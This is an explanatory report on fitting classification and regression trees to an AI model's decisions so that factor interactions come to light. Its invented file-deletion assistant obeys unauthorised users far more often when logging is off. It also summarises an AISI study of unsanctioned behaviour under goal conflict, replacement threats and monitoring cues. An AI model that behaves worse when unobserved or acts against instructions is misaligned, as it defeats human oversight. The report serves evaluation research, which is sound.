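# Using classification and regression trees to find interactions in an AI model's decisions, and the limits of the method

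## What a decision tree fitted to a model's decisions is for

A decision tree is an ordered set of yes/no questions that sorts cases into groups and gives one prediction for each group. Statisticians mostly fit trees to facts about the world, such as which patients fell ill, but they can also fit a tree to the decisions of another model, called the *target model*, to describe how its output changes with its input. An input property that may affect those decisions, such as whether the user has authority to make the request, is a *factor*. Trees are useful here mainly because they can show how factors combine. One factor may have no effect on the target model's decisions in nearly all cases, but a strong effect when a second factor is present.

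*Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) gives a small tree for a classic data set of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three types. The root, at the top of the tree, splits the flowers by whether the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm. The 50 flowers with shorter petals are all Setosa, so that branch ends there. The tree then splits the other 100 by whether the petal is narrower than 1.75 cm. It labels the 54 narrow ones Versicolour (wrongly in five cases) and the 46 wide ones Virginica (wrongly in one). It would label a new flower with a petal 5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide Versicolour, because the petal is longer than 2.45 cm and narrower than 1.75 cm.

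Each group of cases along the way is a *node*. A *split* is a yes/no question about one factor that divides the cases at a node into two groups. A *leaf* is an end point, and every case that reaches it gets the same prediction. Each later question depends on the answers to earlier ones, which *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees* (2024) treats as a key feature of such trees. For example, the width question comes up only for flowers with long petals.

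The iris tree is a classification tree because its leaves give classes. The leaves of a regression tree give numbers, usually the average of the cases in the leaf. *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, by Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara, includes a regression tree for the hourly earnings of 5,235 heads of families, who averaged $13.02. The first split separates college graduates ($19.48) from everyone else ($10.81). Graduates are split next by age, with $14.17 for those under 30 and $22.00 for the rest. Non-graduates are split next into married men and single people. Age appears only further down that branch, for married men with some education beyond school, and the gap between younger and older is less than half as large. The authors' conclusion that age matters more for college graduates' earnings seems fair, although the age cut-offs differ a little between the two branches.

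Either kind of tree works for yes/no decisions. If you code yes as 1 and no as 0, the average in a leaf is the proportion of yes decisions. A regression tree predicts that proportion, while a classification tree predicts the more common answer.

### Whose decisions the tree makes

Sometimes the tree itself makes the decisions. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) uses a decision tree as its classifier to make the final decisions explainable. The path from root to leaf is then the whole reason for the output, but it isn't always a good explanation. *ACT* (2025) shows trees that the standard CART algorithm built from the words in a text, and some of their splits depend on single words like "our" or "any". Such trees are easy to follow but explain very little. The paper's alternative puts a question in ordinary language at each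 split and has a language model answer it. This makes the tree easier to read, but how the language model reaches each answer is opaque.

A *surrogate tree* is a decision tree trained to predict the target model's outputs rather than the true answers. If the target model wrongly rejects a loan application, a good surrogate predicts the rejection. The surrogate describes the target model's decisions but doesn't replace the model. Surrogates can also take other forms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote formulas to imitate 32 clinical models that it could only query. On one standard measure, its formulas were more faithful than an analyst's for 28 of the 32 models. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and a formula that long may explain little to a reader. Surrogate trees face the same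 trade-off between faithfulness and size.

The most important use for this report is analyzing an experiment on a language model. The model's input is a prompt rather than a row of factors, so a researcher picks a few features of the prompt, varies them, records the model's choice each time, and fits a tree to the resulting table. This is still a surrogate tree, but a narrow one, because it predicts the choice only from the features the researcher varied.

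In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this design at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but analysed it with regression rather than trees. They studied "unsanctioned" behaviour, roughly actions that humans would disapprove of, in 23 language models and 11 simulated workplaces. They collected 628,653 samples, setting 12 factors at random and independently of one another. These included whether the AI's goals conflicted with those of the humans and whether the text implied that a human would review its actions. The institute's plain-language summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, gives the example of an AI that deletes important messages. If it deletes them less often when told that humans are monitoring it, its decisions are probably sensitive to whether humans would notice. If the rate stays the same, monitoring probably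 plays little part.

A tree fitted to a language model's choices can predict them very well even if the model computes them in some other way, and researchers disagree about how closely the tree reflects the model's computation. Training a model to follow a tree doesn't settle the question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) finetuned 720 small language models to follow hidden decision trees over ten named fields, which in one scenario include user authorisation and logging. They kept only models that matched their assigned tree in more than 95% of validation cases, but they still do not claim that the models encode their policies as explicit trees.

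### An invented example: the assistant and the files

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company uses an AI assistant that can delete files. In each test case, a user asks it to delete some files, and it either complies or refuses. The cases vary in whether the user is authorised, whether logging is on (so the deletion will be recorded), and whether the request is urgent. These three factors give eight combinations, with 100 decisions in each.

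| User authorised | Logging on | Request urgent | Decisions | Complied | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Yes | No | No | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| No | Yes | No | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| No | No | Yes | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| No | No | No | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Overall, the assistant complies 520 times out of 800, or 65%. The numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy to check; real counts would scatter around these rates.

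The *main effect* of a factor is the average change in the decision rate when that factor changes. The model complies with 40% of requests from unauthorised users and 90% of requests from authorised users, so authorisation has a main effect of 50 percentage points. Switching logging on lowers the rate from 80% to 50%, a main effect of minus 30 points. Urgency has no main effect.

The average effect of logging is correct, but it fits neither group of users. Logging changes nothing for authorised users and lowers the rate by 60 points for unauthorised users. This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. The size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement, so a claim about one should state the scale. Here the interaction is 60 percentage points. Anyone worried about the assistant would care much more about this number than about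 the average, because it means that the assistant mostly does what unauthorised people ask when there is no record.

### What regression does with the same table

Regression is the usual tool for separating the effects of several factors. Linear regression predicts an outcome by adding a fixed amount for each factor present to a starting value. The best fit to the example starts at 55% for an unauthorised request without logging, adds 50 points for authorisation and subtracts 30 for logging. It therefore predicts a rate of 105% for an authorised request without logging, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 100%.

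Logistic regression avoids impossible rates by doing the addition on another scale. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Logistic regression adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *c*₁ × authorised + *c*₂ × logging + *c*₃ × urgent

where each factor counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A fixed contribution on this scale multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer it for rare behaviour, and their reason is easy to see: a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is a much bigger relative change.

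Neither form of regression recovers the pattern in the example as long as each factor has only its own separate term.

| User | Logging | Actual rate | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Off | 90% | 105% | 97% |
| Authorised | On | 90% | 75% | 83% |
| Unauthorised | Off | 70% | 55% | 63% |
| Unauthorised | On | 10% | 25% | 17% |

Both spread the effect of logging over all users, so they predict that authorised users will fare worse with logging on and understate how far the rate falls for unauthorised users.

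Adding an interaction term to the linear regression fixes this. The term is an extra amount that applies only when two factors are present together. The regression then starts at 70%, adds 20 points for authorisation, subtracts 60 for logging, and adds 60 when both are present, which reproduces the table exactly. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) uses this kind of regression for a prompt experiment on GPT-5 with six settings. A starting value and five effects, including interactions, can match the average of every setting, so a tree adds little when there are so few settings.

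Someone has to write each interaction term into the equation, and twelve factors make 66 pairs and 220 triples. The factors in *Propensity Inference* have between two and eight values each, which gives more than seven million possible combinations, far more than the study's samples could cover. Its main equation has one term per factor and none for pairs. This is reasonable for comparing the average influence of factors, which was the study's aim, but it leaves some results hard to interpret. For instance, the implied human review had a large effect less often than most of the strategic factors, and not consistently in the expected direction. Without interaction terms, the equation can't show whether review matters little to these models or matters a good deal in combination with another factor, as logging does in the invented example, with the effect hidden by the average.

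A tree requires no such list in advance. One that fits the example looks like this:

```
Is the user authorised?
|-- yes: complies in 90% of 400 cases
|-- no:  Is logging on?
         |-- yes: complies in 10% of 200 cases
         |-- no:  complies in 70% of 200 cases
```

The tree uses the logging question on only one branch and doesn't use urgency at all. A regression tree gives the three compliance rates, while a classification tree would only predict "complies", "refuses" and "complies", losing the difference between 90% and 70%. This is a good reason to keep the rates even when the decision is yes or no.

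### From survey data to neural networks

Trees of this kind were first used to look for interactions. In 1963, James Morgan and John Sonquist published Automatic Interaction Detection (AID), a method for large surveys with many possible explanations of outcomes such as income. Morgan and colleagues credit William Belson with proposing a way to divide up samples in market research in 1959. They describe the same problem as the example above, where an effect may differ between subgroups of the population and a method that adds up separate effects will miss this. Researchers had long searched for such subgroups by hand. In *Searching for Structure*, Sonquist, Baker and Morgan (1973) present the program as a simulation of that search that follows a strategy fixed in advance and gives reproducible results.

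AID used *greedy splitting*. At each node it tried the available splits and chose the one that left the least variation within the two new groups, without looking ahead to later splits. It then repeated this inside each group. THAID, a sister program from 1972, did the same for classes. Loh recounts that statisticians were slow to take an interest, and some of those who did were critical. Einhorn showed by simulation in 1972 that AID could badly overfit, finding patterns in chance variation. In 1973 Doyle pointed out that when two factors are highly correlated, the tree may show only one of them, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the other is unimportant.

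*Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone, revived the subject and gave the CART algorithm its name. CART kept the greedy search, which for classes can use Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. Its main novelty was to grow a tree that is too large and then cut it back to the size that predicts best on held-out data. (CART also has "surrogate splits", which stand in for a split when a value is missing. They have nothing to do with surrogate trees.)

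AID and CART grew trees from records of what had actually happened. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) instead grew trees to predict a neural network's classifications. They tested their algorithm, TREPAN, on four problems, including the diagnosis of heart disease and the voting records of members of the US Congress. They reported accuracy (agreement with the true answers) separately from *fidelity* (agreement with the network). On the heart data, the tree agreed with the network in 94.1% of test cases and with the true diagnosis in 81.8%, while the network was right in 84.5%. Across the four problems, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, and no tree had more than 15 splits.

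The trees that TREPAN drew from the networks were also more accurate on all four problems than trees that a conventional algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data, although the difference on one problem was not statistically significant. This may be partly because TREPAN had more cases to work with. The heart data covered only 303 patients, and an ordinary tree has fewer of them to learn from after each split. A network can classify any number of made-up patients, and Craven and Shavlik had TREPAN consider at least 1,000 cases before it chose each split. They noted that the same procedure could work on other opaque systems, because it only needs answers to queries and doesn't examine the network's internals. It could therefore be used on a language model that answers prompts, once someone has decided which prompts to send and how to record the replies.

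## Choosing the cases and recording the model's decisions

A surrogate tree can describe only the decisions that someone collected, so many of its faults date from before anyone fits it. The work goes in this order:

1. State the question, including the version of the target model and the setting it works in.
2. Choose the factors and decide how to code each one.
3. Choose the inputs: which combinations of factor values to send, and how often.
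4. Query the target model.
5. Record what it did in each case.
6. Set some cases aside for testing before fitting anything.

For the file-deletion assistant, a usable question is whether anything besides authorisation changes how often it deletes files on request. "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague to help in choosing what to vary. The question should also state the setting, because the answer may depend on the operator's standing instructions and on the temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

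Yes/no factors are the easiest to code, but some factors need more values. The threat factor in the AISI study has three values: the AI faces replacement, some other threat, or no threat. "Other" covers both milder threats to the same AI and threats to a different AI, so a split involving it would be hard to interpret. Narrower values would help, but they would increase the number of combinations.

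A factor's measured effect also depends on how prominently the text presents it. Järviniemi and colleagues found small effects for "action efficacy", whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its aim. But they had written this factor into the scenarios more subtly than goal conflict, which often took up several paragraphs. If the deletion prompts mentioned logging in one line at the end of a long document, the tree might leave logging out even though a prominent notice would change the assistant's behaviour.

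The label for each case is what the target model did, not what it should have done. Suppose that company policy is to delete files for authorised users and refuse everyone else. A tree trained on the correct answers would have one split, on authorisation. It would describe the policy perfectly, but it would not show that the assistant carries out 70% of unlogged, unauthorised requests. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, make the general point that a closer approximation to a model is a better interpretation of it even if the model performs badly.

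The analyst should define what counts as complying before sending the first query, because the assistant might delete only half the files or ask for confirmation. In one AISI environment, a user tells the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead. Järviniemi and colleagues counted this as unsanctioned, although they accept that asking may be well-intentioned. Recording "asked first" as a separate value would let the analyst fit the tree once with those cases counted as complying and once with them counted as not complying.

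The record should also include failed queries. About 6% of the AISI samples failed to complete, and the team traced over 95% of the recorded errors to outside infrastructure rather than to the test environment. If runs had tended to crash just after a deletion, leaving out those cases would have made the models look better than they were.

A random fifth of the cases is a reasonable share to hold back for testing, with all repeats of a prompt kept on the same side of the split so that the test doesn't reuse prompts from the training data. A good test result applies only to the kind of inputs in the test. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) extracted trees from language models with a mathematical guarantee of fidelity, but this type of guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution.

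### Which combinations to send

The plan that needs the fewest cases changes one factor at a time from a fixed starting point. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) rejects this plan for testing the parts of a coding agent, because two parts that help only in combination would both look useless. The plan can also hide an interaction in the deletion assistant's decisions. The assistant complies with 90% of authorised, logged, non-urgent requests. From that starting point, removing authorisation lowers the rate to 10%, while switching logging off or adding urgency doesn't change it. None of these comparisons includes an unauthorised request without logging, so authorisation would look like the only factor that matters even if logging affected how the assistant handles unauthorised requests.

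A full factorial design avoids this by running every combination. The invented example does so with its eight rows, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) does so for three factors with three values each, which makes 27 conditions. If each combination gets the same number of queries, no factor is correlated with any other. The trouble is the cost:

| Yes/no factors | Combinations | Queries at 100 per combination |
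|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 800 |
| 6 | 64 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 409,600 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 104,857,600 |

Experimenters in other fields often run a planned half of the combinations. This causes aliasing, which means they can't distinguish certain effects from one another. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes an experiment called ENACT that randomised 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of 64 combinations of six changes to feedback. The design could separate pairwise interactions from one another, but not all of the three-way ones.

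Halving the design does much more damage when there are only three factors. If you keep the four rows of the deletion table in which the request is urgent exactly when authorisation and logging are both present or both absent, then among unauthorised users every unlogged request is urgent and every logged one is not. A tree could split these requests on urgency instead of logging, with rates of 70% and 10%, and fit the data just as well as the true pattern. Half designs are usually defended on the grounds that complicated interactions are probably negligible, but that assumption is hard to justify when the aim is to find them.

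Random combinations, with the value of every factor drawn independently for each query, are usually the better choice for a tree with many factors. With 12 yes/no factors and 10,000 queries, each of the 4,096 combinations comes up only 2.4 times on average. But any two factor values occur together in about 2,500 cases and any three in about 1,250, which is how many cases a leaf three splits down would hold. The tree needs enough cases in its nodes, so it doesn't matter much that most combinations are nearly empty.

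Survey researchers have long used conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles whose attributes the researcher draws at random from a distribution fixed in advance (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave 10,000 random pairs of immigration applicants to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now old models, and asked which applicant to admit. Each applicant had nine attributes. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025), which simulates the same survey, lists between 2 and 11 values for each attribute, which makes 1,478,400 possible profiles. The 20,000 profiles in the experiment could cover at most 1.4% of them.

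That was enough to estimate average effects. For example, GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had once entered the country without authorisation. But the analysis had no interaction terms, so it couldn't show whether any other attribute led GPT-4 to accept such an applicant. Fitting a tree to the same choices could have been a way to look for one.

A researcher using a random design must also choose a *query distribution*, the mix of inputs on which the target model's decisions are collected. An even mix is convenient, but it's still a choice, and the mix can determine which factor the tree splits on first.

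The third option is to use inputs as they occur, such as the assistant's real request logs. These show how the model behaves in the cases it receives, and nobody has to invent them. But they may contain few or no examples of the combination that matters. If the company switches logging off only during maintenance by authorised staff, its request logs will contain no unauthorised requests made with logging off. The tree will then show that the assistant complies with 90% of authorised requests and 10% of the others. These rates are accurate for the cases in the logs, but they don't show how the assistant would respond to an unauthorised request with logging off.

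The source of natural data also matters. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) compared models of diabetes risk trained on patients from two healthcare providers. One provider had diagnosed "impaired fasting glucose" in 10% of its patients and the other in 1%, and the diagnosis never appeared in the explanations of models trained on the second provider's patients. Its absence may be due to the models as much as to the explanations, since the models had learned from different patients. For an AI assistant, a sensible compromise is to use random combinations to look for interactions, then use real logs to see how often the worrying ones occur.

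### Correlated factors and impossible combinations

Doyle's warning about AID, that a tree may show only one of two highly correlated factors, applies here too. A small change in the data may decide which factor appears, and the one that does may have no effect at all. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, met this problem when they audited five current language models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications identical except for the applicant's name. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 on a five-point scale. But that subsample had paired the names with different applications, and under the original wording the Black names in it already averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the comparison group. The difference was 0.01 after they separated race from application, but a tree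 grown on the raw ratings might well have split on race.

Randomising each factor independently prevents such correlations but produces strange cases. One of Mao and Zhao's sample prompts describes a construction worker from Germany who wants to escape political or religious persecution. Other combinations are impossible. If the deletion experiment had separate factors for "is the system administrator" and "is authorised to delete files", some prompts would describe an administrator who isn't authorised to delete files. The model's answers to such prompts reveal little about its normal behaviour, and the contradiction may suggest to the model that it is being tested. The tree would still average these answers into its leaves or use a split to separate them.

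Leaving out the impossible cases brings back some correlation, because every remaining administrator is authorised. It's cleaner to merge the two factors into one with three values: administrator, other authorised user and unauthorised user. Limiting the number of features in a prompt also creates correlation, because the presence of one makes the others less likely, so a design has to balance them carefully. *TCARD* (2026) plans experiments under such a limit, because too many instructions at once tend to confuse a language model, and its case study is restricted to 21 runs.

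### Generating new cases for each node

All of these designs fix the inputs before the tree exists, so the deeper nodes may run short of cases. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN dealt with this by querying the network again at each node. Bastani and colleagues developed the idea for inputs made up of numbers, in a procedure known as active sampling:

1. Model the input distribution. The algorithm fits a mixture of bell curves to the original inputs, which gives it a way to generate new ones that look roughly similar.
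2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf and predicts the target model's most common output.
3. For each leaf, generate a fixed number of new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to it. If the path requires age over 50, the algorithm samples only from the part of each curve above 50.
4. Run the target model on these inputs and use its outputs as labels.
5. Find the split that most reduces the mixture of outputs, counting each leaf in proportion to how often inputs reach it.
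6. Split the leaf with the largest gain, and repeat until the tree reaches a chosen size or no split helps.

The older "born-again" method generates inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. If 1% of inputs reach it, the method must generate about 100 for each one it keeps, whereas sampling inside the node produces only usable cases. Bastani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited data. This removes sampling error, but the tree may still not be the best possible one.

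They tested the method in 2017 on models that are tiny by current standards. The diabetes model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. It used 384 features to sort patients into high and low risk, with 404 patients for training and 174 for testing. The forest performed badly, with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of only 0.24 out of a possible 1. But the surrogate had to match the forest's predictions, not the patients' true risk. With 1,000 new inputs per node, it matched the forest better than CART and the born-again method did at every tree size they tried.

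The tree also revealed an interaction. It classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several apparently irrelevant diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently and may have received advice. Abdominal pain had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk over all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, so a ranking of features by overall influence would have missed the effect.

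More samples made the trees more repeatable, though not completely so. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model with 2,000 samples per node, 52% of corresponding nodes were identical on average, against 22% for the born-again method. With 20,000 samples, these figures rose to 67% and 25%.

The cart-pole model balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Bastani and colleagues report that a 31-node tree matched the model's decisions on 86.8% of test cases, compared with 83.8% for a CART tree. When the trees were used to control the cart, the first scored 190.0 and the CART tree 35.6, compared with 200.0 for the model itself. The trees performed very differently despite a gap of only three percentage points in agreement, presumably because some wrong pushes matter far more than others.

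A prompt experiment doesn't need bell curves, which are a poor model of yes/no factors. Once the deletion tree has split on authorisation, you can write 500 more unauthorised requests with logging and urgency set at random. Because these extra cases over-represent one branch, they should count for less when you calculate overall rates. The test cases should still come from the original mix.

### Random replies, wording and graders

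A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 runs. Even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness, 5% to 12% got different verdicts, partly because of small hardware differences and partly because the grader was inconsistent. Larger models may be steadier, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies.

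Repeating a query gives a rate instead of a single verdict. The standard error of a rate *p* measured on *n* queries is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a true rate of 70% has a standard error of 14 percentage points with 10 queries and 5 points with 100. In a random design with many factors, not every combination needs 100 queries, because a query on a new combination adds to the evidence in every node it passes through. Such a query is often a better use of money than another repeat.

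Repeating a random subset is still worthwhile, because it shows how much of the variation is chance. Järviniemi and colleagues ran some of their configurations 29 more times and found that a regression with extra, environment-specific factors explained roughly half of the variation that any function of the factors could explain, with large differences between cases. In the deletion example, even a perfect tree would match only 85% of individual decisions, because the assistant doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation.

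Evidence on whether a prompt's wording affects the output is mixed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) and *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) both cite earlier work in which paraphrases or small changes in a prompt altered the output. But Vohra and Ravikiran found no detectable effect from two paraphrases of their hiring instructions, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that rephrasing a user's instructions made almost no difference. List order did matter in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, where applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race.

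It is worth writing several versions of each factor value, choosing among them at random, and recording which one was used. This takes little effort and helps guard against mistaking an effect of the wording for an effect of the factor. For example, if every unlogged prompt contains the sentence "Logging is off for maintenance", the assistant may be responding to the reassuring mention of maintenance, but the tree would attribute the whole effect to logging.

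Large experiments often use another language model to grade the replies, and its mistakes distort the rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the grader recognises real compliance and *q*₀ the chance that it recognises a real refusal. For a true compliance rate θ, the measured rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, the deletion assistant's rates of 90%, 70% and 10% become 84%, 72% and 36%. Logging still makes no difference for authorised users, but its effect for unauthorised users shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36. A grader with constant error rates multiplies every difference by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1.

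Errors that depend on the factors are worse, because they can create an interaction. If the grader misses a fifth of real compliance when logging is on, perhaps because those replies are longer, authorised users' measured rate falls from 90% to 72%, and the tree may split on a difference that doesn't exist. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ from human-labelled examples and uses those estimates to correct the rate. The labelled examples should come from the same design as the experiment, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends for content moderation. For a tree, I think they should also cover each important branch separately. With the deletion assistant, you can skip the grader and check whether the files are gone.

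The hardest problem is a factor that nobody thought to vary, since a tree can't split on a column that isn't in the table. In one AISI environment, a model reviewed transcripts of other AI runs for cheating, and a random seed determined which transcripts it saw. Neither of the study's regressions included the seed, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this is why both predicted gpt-oss-120b's behaviour so poorly there. Repeats can show that a factor is missing. If ten versions of the unauthorised, unlogged request have compliance rates between 40% and 95%, with 100 queries each, chance is an unlikely explanation, and something besides the three factors must be affecting the model's decisions.

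Whether the model recognises a test is a factor of this sort. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to explain in their own words the purpose of comparisons between identical applications, and 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. You can record whether a model mentions a test, but you can't directly set whether it recognises one, as you can set logging. Recognition may also result from the other factors, so it shouldn't simply go into the tree as another input.

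### The AISI experiment

The AISI study's data come closest to what a tree for a language model would need. Six of its 12 factors, including goal conflict, threats and human review, are "strategic", meaning that they change what the AI could gain or lose by acting against instructions. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to consult humans. The 11 environments include an email assistant, a spam filter and a security analyst. GPT-5 graded the results against a written description of the unsanctioned act for each environment.

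The researchers drew factors independently but with unequal probabilities: 75% of runs had a goal conflict, and only 5% had the most detailed instruction against misaligned behaviour. This produced more of the behaviour they wanted to study, but left very few samples of some combinations. For example, that detailed instruction, a requirement to consult humans (also 5%) and an act that wouldn't achieve its aim (15%) should occur together in about 236 of the 628,653 samples, an average of less than one for each pairing of a model with an environment.

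Järviniemi and colleagues then fitted Bayesian logistic regressions, which start from vague assumptions about each effect and update them with the data. When they pooled results, they gave each pairing of model and environment its own starting rate but used the same effect for each factor throughout. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the regressions explained, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. This share didn't clearly change with capability. Goal instructions and goal conflict were the most influential strategic factors, and AISI estimates that they increase the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5.

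Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare at first that the team usually saw none and had to rewrite the environments to produce some. This risks circular analysis. For example, a researcher might rewrite the deletion prompt until the assistant deletes files for an unauthorised user with logging off, then switch logging on and see the deletion rate fall. Some of that fall would have happened even with logging off, because the researcher chose the prompt for its high rate in that condition, and the high rate was partly luck. A tree would then split on logging partly because of that luck.

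To reduce the bias, the AISI team tested each rewrite on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This is a good precaution and easy to copy, but it doesn't fully remove the bias, because the most common combinations still had the most influence on the rewriting. It also doesn't make the environments typical of ordinary use.

The study includes only one exploratory test of interactions between its factors. It tested whether action efficacy matters more with goal instructions, without oversight or with certain reasoning instructions, and found nothing significant. Järviniemi and colleagues gave three reasons for going no further: interactions are harder to estimate, may average out across models and environments, and are probably smaller than main effects. The first two reasons are sound and also apply to trees, but the third is a guess that a search for interactions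 should test.

The results already suggest that effects depend on the model and the environment. Adding more irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. For the more capable half of the models, much of the effect of goal conflict came from the chip-purchase environment, where the newest Claude models in the study almost never disobeyed without a goal conflict.

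Pooling all the runs into one tree would be a mistake, partly because some environments lack some factors. Four environments never vary the threat, and only 5% to 6% of their runs were unsanctioned, compared with 21% overall. If an analyst recorded those runs as "no threat", threats would seem to raise the rate simply because they occur in the other environments, where the rate is higher. Many individual pairings of a model and an environment can't support a tree either, because the model's decisions don't vary. GPT-5, for example, did nothing unsanctioned in ten of the 11 environments.

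A better starting point would be Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the chip-purchase environment, where it produced 1,326 unsanctioned outcomes in 2,498 runs. If nearly all of these came from the three-quarters of runs with a goal conflict, about 70% of the goal-conflict runs had unsanctioned outcomes, and a tree could be used to look for the factors that separate them from the other 30%. AISI has published the transcripts, so anyone can try this without querying the model again.

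## Growing and pruning the tree with CART

CART builds a tree from the table of decisions in two stages. It grows a tree that is larger than the data can support, then cuts it back:

1. Put all the training cases in one node, the root.
2. List every candidate split, meaning every yes/no question about one factor that would leave at least one case on each side.
3. Score each candidate by how much less mixed the decisions are within the two groups than in the node as a whole.
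4. Divide the cases using the split with the best score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 separately in each of the two groups.
6. Stop at a node when all its decisions are the same, when it has too few cases to divide, or when no split improves the score.
7. Prune the finished tree by removing branches that improve the fit too little to justify their extra leaves.

Step 4 makes the search greedy. According to *Decision Trees*, the guide to scikit-learn's popular Python version of CART, this is because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for all large problems. The other common free version is rpart, an R package. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019) explains that the package has a different name because CART is a trademark.

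### Candidate splits and computing cost

A yes/no factor gives one candidate split, so the deletion example has three candidates at the root.

A numeric factor gives one candidate split for each gap between neighbouring values in the data. If the requests named 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 files, there would be three possible thresholds. The threshold of 2.45 cm in the iris tree is halfway between the longest Setosa petal (1.9 cm) and the shortest petal of the other two types (3.0 cm). Only the order of the values matters, so replacing a factor by its logarithm doesn't change the possible groups, as Penn State's *Lesson 11* points out.

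Splits on different factors can also produce the same groups. The iris tree in the scikit-learn guide first splits on petal width, at 0.80 cm, instead of petal length. Either split separates the same 50 Setosa flowers from the rest, so the two score equally and the choice between them is arbitrary.

For a factor with unordered categories, CART considers every way of dividing the categories into two sets. With *k* categories there are 2^(*k*−1) − 1 ways (TIBCO, *Classification Trees*). The three-valued user factor (administrator, other authorised user, unauthorised user) has three candidate splits, but a factor with 30 categories has 536,870,911. In *Brief history of classification and regression trees*, Loh (2015) shows an rpart tree that predicted which wheels drive a car, using factors that included the make, and took 22 hours of computing time.

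For yes/no decisions, the program can use a shortcut. It orders the categories by compliance rate and considers only the cuts along that order, so 30 categories give 29 candidate splits. The shortcut also works for numeric outcomes, but not for outcomes with three or more unordered values, such as "complied", "refused" and "asked first". This is another reason to fit the tree twice, counting "asked first" as compliance once and as refusal once. Even with this shortcut, a factor with many categories has more chances to look useful by luck.

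The Python version doesn't accept categories directly, so the analyst has to turn each one into its own yes/no column. A split can then separate only one category from all the others, so grouping several categories takes several splits.

Growing a tree from yes/no factors takes very little computation. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the time to build a balanced tree is proportional to the number of cases, times the number of factors, times the logarithm of the number of cases. For 10,000 decisions and 12 factors, this is about 1.6 million basic steps, which take well under a second. Querying the target model takes far more computation.

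### Gini impurity and the gain from a split

CART usually scores classification splits with *Gini impurity*, the chance that two cases drawn at random from a node, with replacement, have different classes. If *p*ₖ is the proportion of cases in class *k*, then

Gini = Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

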